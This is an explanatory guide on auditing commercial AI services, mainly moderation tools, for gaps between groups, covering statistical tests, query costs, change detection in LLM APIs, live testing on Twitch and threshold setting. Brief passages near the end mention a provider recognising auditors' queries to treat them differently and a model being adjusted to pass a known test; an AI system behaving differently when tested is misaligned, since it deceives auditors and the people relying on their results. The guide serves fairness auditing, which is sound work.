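The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets looser limits:

1. Multiply 0.05 by each p-value's position in the list and divide by the number of tests.
2. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit.
3. Count that gap and all the earlier ones as significant.

Here are both methods applied to five invented tests.

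| Position | P-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four gaps are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm's method limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5%, so it suits an auditor who is about to accuse a named company. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged gaps to 5%, if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. That is enough for deciding which gaps to investigate further.

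Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect. The ten-point gap with 400 posts per group has a p-value of about 0.001, but Holm's first limit for 160 tests is 0.0003. If that gap were the strongest of the 160, it would no longer be statistically significant. An auditor with a few main questions should therefore name them in advance, correct only for those, and treat other results as leads for further testing. The correction must count every test of the main questions, including any left out of the report.

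### Showing that a gap is small

The interval from −2 to 22 points means the service could be missing hate against one group at a rate 22 percentage points higher than hate against another. A provider might still accurately describe this result as "no significant difference", because the interval includes zero.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two medicines work alike. The burden of proof is reversed, because the service passes only if the data show that any gap is small:

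1. Before seeing any results, choose the largest tolerable gap, such as 5 points in either direction.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the gap, using 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.
3. Pass the service if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and fail it if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

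| Hateful posts per group | Miss rates | 90% interval, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24% and 25% | −4.0 to 6.0 | Insufficient information |
| 1,600 | 24% and 25% | −1.5 to 3.5 | Pass |
| 10,000 | 24% and 26% | 1.0 to 3.0 | Pass |
| 1,600 | 20% and 30% | 7.5 to 12.5 | Fail |

In the third row, the gap would be statistically significant on an ordinary test, although it is well within the tolerance. Someone still has to decide whether 5 points is tolerable, because that is not a statistical question.

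Proving that a gap is small takes a lot of data. If the true gap is one point, the auditor needs about 1,500 hateful posts per group for an 80% chance of a pass, compared with 290 to detect a ten-point gap.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) separates formal findings from early warnings. For a formal finding, they require strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance. For an early warning, they accept more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer real violations. They combine the formal test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but their guarantee covers only groups that don't overlap, so it would not cover an audit that tests both "women" and "Black women".

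### What queries cost

At one query a second, a million queries take about 11.6 days. The roughly five million queries in the moderation audit would have taken about 58 days at that speed, but most of the services accepted queries faster. The table uses the limits and prices that Hartmann and colleagues recorded for their 2024 tests, and these may have changed since.

| | Queries per second | Time for a million queries | Price for a million comments of 300 characters |
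|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 11 hours | Free |
| Amazon | 20 | 14 hours | $300 |
| Google | 10 | 28 hours | $1,500 |
| Microsoft (paid) | 10 | 28 hours | $400 |
| Perspective | 1 | 11.6 days | Free |

The cost of an audit depends as much on the method as on the price per query. A simple error rate needs one query per comment, but the Shapley analysis alone took more than a million queries. The researchers say cost limited their sample size. Auditors also have to pay again to repeat the test on a new version.

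### Stopping early

An auditor can save queries by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this on small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their auditor queried random cases one at a time and checked whether the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points. It declared a violation once some gap above 5 points made the model's answers 16 times as likely as any gap within that limit did. It cleared the model once the evidence favoured a gap within the limit by about five to one.

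When the models predicted high incomes for men and women at rates about 17 percentage points apart, the auditor needed about 200 queries on average. With gaps of about 9 points, it needed about 2,400, and more than a quarter of the runs were still undecided after 4,000. When the gap was in the share of high earners correctly identified, and was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of runs ended undecided. Early stopping therefore saves the most queries when the bias is large. The stopping limits also don't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms.

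An auditor can't safely get the same saving by repeating an ordinary significance test until it gives a positive result. Checking ten times at regular intervals, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 19% chance of a false alarm. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) offers tests that keep the overall chance at 5% however often the auditor looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each new result that the service treats the groups differently. If the service treats them alike, the bets make no money on average and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so reaching $20 is good evidence of a gap.

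### Choosing the next query

Active auditing goes further by choosing each query for what it will add to the estimate. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, in *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier audit of four moderation services, promised guidance on "reinforced sampling strategies" for auditors with limited resources. But the paper describes no procedure and reports no savings. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, supply an actual algorithm for estimating the difference in AUC between two groups. It works on a pool of examples that already have labels:

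1. Query a few examples from each combination of group and label.
2. Train two small language models to imitate the service's scores on those examples. Push one towards the largest possible gap between the groups and the other towards the smallest.
3. Treat the two models' gaps as the upper and lower bounds, and their midpoint as the estimate. Stop if the bounds are close enough together.
4. Otherwise, query the 16 examples on which the two models disagree most, and return to step 2.

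The researchers tested this on two systems, 20 times each. One was a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased, giving it an AUC gap of about 0.14 between comments about White and Black people. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies and had a gap of 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women. The table shows how many queries it took to bring the average error below a target. The comparison method, stratified sampling, picks examples at random but keeps the groups in proportion.

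| | Target error | Active auditing | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the top row is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 5,956 figure runs from 1,268 to 7,652. At the lower end, the saving would be about ninefold. In the GPT-4.1-mini test, even the stricter target allows an error of 0.02, which is at least 44% of the gap and could be as large as the gap.

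A bigger problem is knowing when to stop querying. The researchers knew the true gap and could see when the error fell below 0.02, but a real auditor would have to rely on the bounds. The bounds contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but only 33% to 37% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because the small models imitated it poorly. Hartmann and colleagues therefore warn against treating the bounds as a guarantee when the models are so different.

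Using fewer queries doesn't always save much time or money. In the hate-speech test, this version of the algorithm needed about 40 seconds of computing per query, or 95 minutes for 144 queries. At Perspective's rate of one query a second, 5,956 ordinary queries would take 99 minutes. At Microsoft's 2024 price, the saved queries would have cost about $2.30. The auditor still has to label the whole pool. Active auditing is therefore most useful when a provider charges far more per query or allows only a few hundred.

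The way an auditor chooses examples can also bias the result. Suppose 10% of the harmless comments about a group are borderline, and a service wrongly flags 40% of those and 2% of the rest. Its true false positive rate is 5.8%. If half of the harmless comments the auditor submits are borderline, the raw rate will be 21%. Weighting each kind of comment by its real share corrects this, but only if the auditor knows the shares. The algorithm in *Audit Me If You Can* favours combinations of group and label that it has queried too rarely, but it does not balance other features, such as topic or dialect. In the hate-speech test, a simpler rule that favoured scores near 0.5 needed 8,436 queries to reach the stricter target, more than stratified sampling did.

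An auditor who uses active sampling should also use part of the query budget for a plain random sample. If the active estimate falls well outside the random sample's 95% interval, the auditor should trust the random sample.

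## Whether the tested service is the one people meet

An audit describes only the version of a service and the interface that the auditor tested, even when its sample is large and its confidence interval is narrow. People may encounter a later version, a different interface, or the same model behind software that changes its inputs or outputs.

### Updates after the audit

For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) sent the same test data to commercial AI services several times between 2020 and 2022 to see how much the services changed. They covered six tasks, including spoken commands and image labelling, with three services per task and three or four datasets per service. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset, and some services got worse. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 recordings of spoken digits.

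| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 30.1% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| IBM | 74.7% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Microsoft | 82.7% | 81.1% | 78.3% |

IBM's service had almost the same accuracy in 2020 and 2022, even though about a fifth of its answers changed between 2020 and 2021 alone.

Changed answers matter even when accuracy barely changes. Amazon's sentiment service changed about 10% of its answers on a set of film reviews, while its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Each review had two possible labels, so every changed answer either fixed a mistake or made a new one. Roughly 5% of the reviews must have gone from wrong to right, and slightly more from right to wrong.

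Gaps between groups also changed, and some widened as accuracy improved, so a provider that announces a more accurate version hasn't shown that it is fairer. Google's speech service became much more accurate on the spoken digits, but the gap between speakers with American, French and German accents grew. Microsoft's image labelling improved by about 10 points on one set of photographs, while its gap between pictures of men and women widened.

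An update can also change how many results fall below an integrator's confidence threshold. Between 2020 and 2021, the average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by about 32 points on recordings where its answer stayed the same, although its overall accuracy fell slightly. An integrator that sent every transcript with a confidence below 90% to a human would have sent far fewer in 2021. All these services are several years old, so the figures are not a sound basis for judging today's.

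### Spotting a change through queries

Repeating a full audit every week would cost too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes in a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities with the answer.

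One way to check whether an AI service has changed is to send it the single letter "x" many times, average the logarithm of each probability it returns, and compare the averages with earlier ones. Identical requests give slightly different numbers, so a difference counts as a change only if it is larger than randomly regrouping the old and new results would produce. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training.

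The researchers then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as one provider runs it. Using a stricter rule to avoid false alarms, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and two other providers didn't reply. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

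Most endpoints don't return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for these that needs only the text of the answer. At its lowest randomness setting, a language model picks the word with the highest score. With some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing in the answers.

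The researchers look for five such prompts, record 50 answers to each, and then send each prompt three more times at every check. If two words are equally likely, all three repeats will give the same word a quarter of the time, but this would happen by chance for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

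Both methods are cheap enough to run constantly, but neither shows what changed or whether any group is worse off. New hardware can trigger an alarm, as can a new model. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the group comparisons. Resellers are harder to monitor because the systems behind them may change too often to leave a stable history. *KBF* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a reseller's answers with those of the official service.

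Moderation services are easier to monitor for changes because they return scores. An auditor can send the same few hundred sentences at the start and end of a study and check whether the scores have changed, and integrators can keep running this check after the study ends.

### The five moderation services since 2024

Perspective, one of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help moving to another service. It says demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

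After that date, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests of Perspective or check whether its gaps have narrowed. A newspaper that uses it needs a replacement, and also a new threshold, because services score on different scales.

OpenAI had already released a newer moderation model by the time Achara and Chhabra ran their audit. The results for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are evidence about those services in 2024, and the companies may have changed the models since then without renaming the products.

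### The developer interface and the website

Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation through the developer interface. This method suits a newspaper, whose software connects the same way, but it may not show what the public sees in a provider's own app.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the answers Gemini and ChatGPT gave through the developer interface with those they gave on the website. In October 2025, they put the same 100 sensitive statements and questions to each service both ways. Judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated, if either. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs had the more moderated answer on the website, then how many had it through the developer interface.

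| Judge | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive than the developer interfaces. Every row points that way, but only the gaps in Claude's judgments are too large to attribute to chance, and Claude agreed with the human judges on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which rated each answer on its own, gave the opposite result for Gemini, labelling 89% of the developer interface's answers as moderated and 78% of the website's.

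The design also leaves other explanations open. The researchers collected one answer per question from each interface, so a difference between interfaces could be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. They didn't include harmless questions for comparison either.

The interfaces clearly behaved differently, even if it is uncertain which one filtered more. Gemini's answers were 34% longer on average through the developer interface than on the website, while ChatGPT's were almost twice as long on the website. An auditor who wants to assess the public product should therefore test it directly, although this is slow. Lipphardt and colleagues couldn't get automated queries through to the websites and entered all 200 by hand.

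A provider could also recognise auditors' queries and treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids detectable query patterns for this reason. Auditors should also guard against this by sampling outputs independently, for example from volunteers' own accounts.

### Software in front of the model

An integrator's own software can do more damage than the model. In their dictation study, Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper on their own servers and tried placing a speech detector in front of it. The detector removes the parts of a recording that it classifies as non-speech. The table shows word error rates with two detectors, Silero and TEN.

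| | Ordinary speech, quiet room | Whispered, one speaker | Whispered, 107 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper receives all audio | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Silero drops "silence" | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| TEN drops "silence" | 7.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% |

With Silero, most of the errors on whispered speech were missing words. The 51.4% comes from only 16 recordings, but the loss was also large across 107 speakers, with the number who had an error rate of at least 20% rising from 20 to 62. Accuracy on ordinary speech did not drop, so a developer who tried the app in a normal voice would not have noticed the problem.

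Making Silero more sensitive helped only a little, and the error rate for the first speaker's whispers never fell below 41%. TEN did far less harm because it classed 79% of short slices of whispered audio as speech, compared with 37% for Silero.

Integrators have a good reason to use a speech detector. Without one, this version of Whisper wrote stray text for six of ten recordings that contained no speech. With the Silero detector removing silence, it wrote none. But the detector may also remove the words of people who can't speak loudly. An audit that sent complete recordings straight to Whisper would miss this problem, and so would a close inspection of the model, because the words are lost outside it.

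### Testing inside Twitch

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, Twitch's tool for holding back harmful messages, on the live site. Twitch is a video streaming site where viewers chat as they watch. The researchers surveyed 43 large platforms for one with adjustable moderation where they could post hate speech without exposing the public to it. On Twitch, they could set up streams that only they watched.

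They used three automated accounts:

1. The first posted test messages in the chat.
2. The second acted as an ordinary viewer and recorded which messages appeared.
3. The third received Twitch's notices about the messages that AutoMod held back, including the reason.

Researchers sent about 300,000 messages on Twitch from December 2024 to January 2025, including more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. The table shows the share of dataset comments that Twitch blocked with the relevant filters at their strictest setting. One of the datasets, DynaHate, consists of sentences written to fool hate-speech detectors.

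| | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On the DynaHate dataset, Twitch's filters blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate. In a separate comparison, Twitch's AutoMod caught 24% of hateful messages, while seven general-purpose language models given Twitch's guidelines and no examples caught between 72% and 86%.

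AutoMod seems to rely heavily on slurs. The researchers took 110 hateful posts that it had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur. Twitch then blocked all 110. They also had a language model use 20 sensitive expressions in educational or empowering statements. Twitch's rules allow such uses, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These statements were deliberately difficult, so the 16% in the table is a better guide to how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in general.

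Testing the live product also showed that some messages never appeared in the chat but didn't trigger a notice from AutoMod either, which Twitch's documentation doesn't mention. Most of these messages contained particular slurs, so Shukla and colleagues suspect that an earlier filter removes them. It appears to account for about 55% of the blocked hate about sex, sexuality and gender, but only 6% of the blocked hate about disability. An audit of AutoMod alone would have missed this filter, although both affect viewers and streamers.

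Even this test left out part of what viewers experience. The streams had no audience and no human moderators, who might have caught hate that AutoMod let through. The messages were also unconnected sentences in English. That probably made little difference to AutoMod, since it blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not harmless ones appeared between them.

### What queries can't show

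Shukla and colleagues could infer that an extra filter existed, but not how it worked or why Twitch had added it. Casper and colleagues cite such gaps as a reason to demand more than black-box access. They also argue that auditors can find failures by querying a system, but not learn how to repair them. A developer can train a model on the cases it failed without fixing the underlying fault, or adjust its answers to a known test. A system may also pass simple tests for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

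Queries also can't prove that a failure never happens. To show that a chatbot doesn't pander to users' politics, an auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor with access to the model's internal signals could check them for any trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal. Finding none would be much stronger evidence, though Casper and colleagues accept that methods for reading these signals are still imperfect.

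The main argument for outside tests is that they need no permission and measure what users receive. A company can't delay them by arguing about access, and the results reflect every filter and detector between the user and the model. Goyal and colleagues' experiment also suggests that seeing inside the model adds little when measuring the size of a gap between groups. Outside tests are therefore better for establishing that people are being harmed, while inside access is more useful for finding the cause and checking the fix.

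Auditors can get more access than queries alone without receiving a full copy of the model. A provider can return probabilities with its answers, which made the hourly checks of 189 endpoints possible. Casper and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. A company could also give auditors a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real ones.

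For the most sensitive systems, auditors could work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both common in financial auditing, would limit leaks.

Much smaller concessions would help with the problems in this section. A moderation provider could attach a version number to every score, announce updates in advance and record which filter blocked a message. These steps would reveal little about the model itself but would let an auditor say exactly which version of the service the results describe.

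### The risks for uninvited auditors

Auditors who test without an invitation may break a product's terms of service, as Shukla and colleagues did by posting hate speech on Twitch. Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts, probably through its automatic fraud protection, although they had stayed within its message rate limit. They needed 30 developer accounts to finish, some registered with temporary phone numbers.

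Shukla and colleagues say that an American case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, protects such research. A federal trial court decided in 2020 that researchers don't commit a crime under the main US computer-hacking law merely by breaking a website's terms. This is much narrower than a right to audit. The decision doesn't bind other courts, in the US or abroad, and it doesn't stop a company from closing researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

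The Twitch researchers sensibly kept the hateful messages out of public view and told Twitch about their findings before publishing them. These steps reduce the harm and may make a dispute less likely, but they don't remove the breach. Before opening the first account, an auditor should take legal advice covering both their own country and the company's.

Asking for permission avoids most of the legal risk, but it warns the company that a test is coming and gives the company a chance to refuse. An integrator that already pays for a service is in a stronger position, because testing is a normal part of using the service. The integrator should still check whether its contract restricts large-scale testing or the publication of results.

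## What an integrator should test, set and monitor

A newspaper that buys a moderation service knows things the provider can't, such as whether its readers mostly discuss football or immigration and how much hate arrives in a normal week. It also sets the threshold, chooses the action and handles appeals. The provider knows what data the model was trained on, who labelled it, which version of the model is running and when that version will change. To predict how often the finished system will fail readers, someone has to combine both kinds of knowledge.

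*Out of Context* (2023), a study of AI sold as a service, shows why the mix of inputs matters. In its test of Amazon's face analysis, the average error in guessing age was 8.4 years for Asian faces. It was 4.9 years for people under 60 and 20 years for people over 60. Amazon could publish all three figures, but only the integrator, such as a travel club for pensioners, knows that the 20-year error applies to its users.

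### Who should carry the burden

Google puts most of the responsibility on the customer. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for its moderation service, invites customers to "define confidence thresholds that are right for your business" and adds that Google "is not responsible for interpreting or using these scores for business decisions". A reasonable argument for this is that a cancer support forum and a games site need different settings, and Google can't choose for both.

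Hartmann and colleagues object that such disclaimers leave customers to judge a service without the means to do so. They want providers to suggest thresholds for particular uses and warn customers of known weaknesses, such as training on open abuse but not on implied hate. They also ask whether providers should be liable when a paid service makes systematic errors and lacks proper guidance. Jigsaw's documentation for Perspective explained where the training data came from and how to set a threshold, so more openness is possible.

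*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose who uses their models, while integrators test the finished system. One reason for this division is that a provider can't remove bias for every purpose at once. For example, a model that can't produce racist language may be useless for finding clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races. The paper also warns that if nobody knows which model is behind a product, providers and integrators can each blame the other.

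Their argument concerns general-purpose models, and it is weaker for a moderation service because the provider can easily foresee its main use. The provider could measure error rates by group once, at several thresholds, and thousands of customers could use the results. Many integrators will struggle to do this themselves. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, found that people building AI products often lack clear guidelines and tools for fairness testing. But published figures can't replace a local test, because the provider doesn't have the newspaper's comments.

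### What company disclosures leave out

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks in their filings, including those from AI. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether these filings cover the harm that AI systems cause. They matched incidents from three public databases to the filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after each one.

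In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information and security flaws, but for fewer than half of discrimination incidents and only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. This makes sense because filings are written for investors and have to mention harm to other people only if it might cost the company money.

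Disclosure of some risks has improved a lot. For harms that demean social groups, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But a general sentence about biased AI can count as a match, and a newspaper can't learn from it which service fails or for whom. Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents in which they only provided the system, but for 24% of those in which they only deployed it, as integrators do.

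The study covers only public companies' securities filings, so it doesn't show how good any provider's technical documentation is. But it does show that an integrator shouldn't treat a missing warning as a sign of safety.

### From error rates to expected errors

An integrator can turn published error rates into a rough forecast. If *N* is the number of posts and *h* is the share that are hateful:

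wrongful flags = *N* × (1 − *h*) × false positive rate

missed hateful posts = *N* × *h* × false negative rate

If a newspaper receives 10,000 comments and 2% are hateful, it has 200 hateful comments and 9,800 harmless ones. The table applies the moderation audit's error rates on Civil Comments to these counts.

| | Wrongful flags | Hateful posts missed | Hateful posts caught | Share of flags that are correct |
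|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 735 | 16 | 184 | 20% |
| Perspective | 323 | 42 | 158 | 33% |

The last column is called precision. In a balanced test with the same error rates, precision would be 92% for Amazon and 96% for Perspective. A balanced test understates wrongful flags on a site where hate is rare, and this newspaper gets 49 harmless comments for every hateful one. For every 10,000 comments, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 98 wrongful flags, while raising the false negative rate by one point adds two missed posts.

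This forecast assumes that the newspaper's comments resemble those in Civil Comments. If its harmless comments were as difficult as those in HateXplain, Amazon's service would wrongly flag about 4,330 of them instead of 735. If its hateful comments were as indirect as those in ToxiGen, the service would miss about 104 instead of 16. Real traffic also includes the disputed comments that the auditors removed from their sample.

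The newspaper can check the false positive rate with little effort. If the service flags 75 of 1,000 random comments from its own site that the newspaper has labeled harmless, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 5.9% to 9.1%, which means roughly 575 to 895 wrongful flags per 10,000 comments. Missed hate is harder to estimate because hateful comments are rare.

### Choosing a threshold

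Since raising the threshold trades wrongful flags for missed hate, the integrator has to decide how bad each error is:

expected cost at threshold *t* = *N* × [(1 − *h*) × FPR(*t*) × *c*₁ + *h* × FNR(*t*) × *c*₂]

Here FPR(*t*) and FNR(*t*) are the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold, *c*₁ is the harm from a wrongful flag and *c*₂ is the harm from a missed hateful post. Both harms can be in any shared unit, since only their ratio affects the choice. They depend on what the newspaper does with flagged comments, so it should decide that first. A wrongful flag that sends a comment to a moderator for ten minutes does much less harm than one that deletes it.

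The same formula can compare services. With the figures above, Amazon's service has the lower expected harm only if a missed hateful post is at least 16 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Below that ratio, Perspective does better. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, however, so this comparison only illustrates the method.

The integrator should calculate the cost at each threshold from its own labelled comments, because a score of 0.09 from a commercial service rarely means that 9% of such comments on a particular site are hateful. If a score were the true probability *p* that a comment is hateful, leaving the comment up would have an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂, and flagging it would have an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. Flagging would then be better when *p* is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is 0.09 if a miss is ten times as bad as wrongly flagging a comment. A high score also doesn't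 mean that the abuse is severe. Google Cloud gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up".

The threshold with the lowest total cost can still be bad for a particular group. In an invented example, a site receives 5,000 posts about each of two groups, and 100 posts in each set are hateful. Missing a hateful post counts as much as ten wrongful flags.

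| Threshold | Wrongful flags, A | Wrongful flags, B | Missed hate, A | Missed hate, B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 490 | 98 | 5 | 30 | 938 |
| 0.7 for both | 196 | 49 | 15 | 50 | 895 |
| 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B | 196 | 98 | 15 | 30 | 744 |

If the site must use one threshold, 0.7 has a lower total cost than 0.5. It avoids 343 wrongful flags, 294 of them on posts about group A, but lets through 30 more hateful posts, 20 of which attack group B. The cost for group B alone rises from 398 to 549, so the site lowers its total cost while making the service worse for B.

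### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The last row of the table supports separate thresholds, which cut the total cost and leave neither group with its worse option. If the service inflates scores for posts about one group, a single threshold flags those posts on weaker evidence of hate.

Using a separate threshold for each group has practical problems. The site must identify the group in every post before it can apply the right threshold, and some posts mention both groups or name neither. The site could remove one of two almost identical insults and keep the other, which is hard to explain to the person whose post was removed. Each threshold also needs enough labelled examples of its own, and a model update may make the adjustment wrong.

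The site would also have to decide what the thresholds should equalise. *Out of Context* describes the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants had a higher false positive rate. The software's maker replied that its positive predictions were equally reliable for both races. When the thing being predicted is more common in one group than another, an imperfect service usually can't satisfy both standards. Suppose a service wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts and misses 20% of hateful posts about each of two groups. If 10% of posts about the first group and 2% of posts about the second are hateful, 64% of its flags will be correct for the first group but only 25% for the second.

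Separate thresholds are easier to defend for posts about a group than for decisions about people. A moderation rule can depend on the words in a post. In face search, however, someone would have to guess the race of the person in the photograph, and in hiring, the employer would apply a different pass mark to each group of applicants, which the law may forbid. A site can often get much of the benefit of separate thresholds more easily by sending every post in a wide band of scores to a human reviewer.

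A better service may also remove the choice between biased false matches and lost correct ones, which Britain's police faced with Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in NPL's test of an Idemia algorithm, every group had 100% correct matches and no false positives across a range of thresholds. Results probably won't be perfect on blurred security footage, but the test is a good reason to compare services before debating settings.

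### Testing before launch

An integrator should first read the documentation for anything that affects the site's own users. Google Cloud lists full support for nine languages and "limited" support for five, including Hindi and Arabic. Urdu isn't on the list, so a newspaper with Urdu-speaking readers should look for another service. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI recommends splitting long text into pieces of under 2,000 characters but doesn't explain what to do if only one piece is flagged. If each piece of a harmless article has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and one flag blocks the article, an article in five pieces has a 23% chance of being blocked.

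The integrator should next build a local test set with the people errors would affect. In the Weizenbaum Institute interview *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025), Hartmann urges providers to recalibrate their services with marginalised communities and charities. A newspaper can do something similar by paying a few readers from each group to write harmless comments they fear a filter would block and to help label disputed comments. It should store information about these readers' identities separately from the moderation system, because a leak could put some of them at risk.

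The newspaper can then run each candidate service on the same comments, find each one's lowest-cost threshold, and compare errors by group. The next step is a limited trial in which the service scores live comments but human moderators still make every decision.

Essex Police's use of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, shows how much a realistic trial can reveal. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the force chose and set up software from the company Corsight. The force began with the supplier's evidence, including a US government test in which false matches ranged from 5 in 10,000 comparisons for White women to 11 in 10,000 for Black women. The assessment presents this as a difference of just 6 in 10,000, although one rate is more than double the other. Even a rate of 10 in 10,000 would produce about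 two false matches for every passer-by checked against a watchlist of 2,000, so police need a much stricter setting than the one used in that test.

In July 2024 the force tested the system on its own officers and got no false positives at a threshold of 45 out of 100. It chose 55 to be cautious and began using the cameras that August. Cambridge researchers did not test the system in realistic conditions until February 2025, when 188 actors walked past police vans. At 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In NPL's test of Corsight's software at the same threshold, which used footage from other deployments, the figure was 89%. An integrator who relied on the 89% would badly overestimate how many wanted people the cameras find.

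In the actors' trial, the system also correctly recognised Black people more often than White people, by about 10 in every 100. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few to measure the gap, but they are enough to make Jennings's conclusion that there was no disparity in incorrect identifications wrong. This trial took place six months after launch, and an integrator should run one like it beforehand.

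Thresholds don't carry over between products. Campaigners pointed out that Essex Police had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" for fairness, a figure that came from tests of a different company's software. The force also asked the police's chief scientific adviser about lowering its threshold from 55 to 51. He advised that a gain of 1.7% in identifications might not justify 0.23% more false alarms. The 0.23% could still affect more people, because it presumably applies to everyone who walks past, about 34,000 faces per deployment, while the 1.7% applies only to the few who are wanted.

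### When reviewers trust the score too much

Human review is the usual response to a high false positive rate, but it works only if the reviewer forms an independent judgment. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially when they are busy and can't easily check it. Hartmann and colleagues cite this risk, called automation bias, but didn't test it.

Amazon's error rates imply 735 wrongful flags. A careful moderator who overturns 90% of them would leave 74 harmless comments blocked. If the moderator accepts half the flags without checking them and overturns 90% of the rest, about 404 stay blocked. Moderators are probably more tempted to skip the check when the system is usually right. Essex recorded 350 positive alerts and four false ones, so an officer could easily work for months without seeing a mistake.

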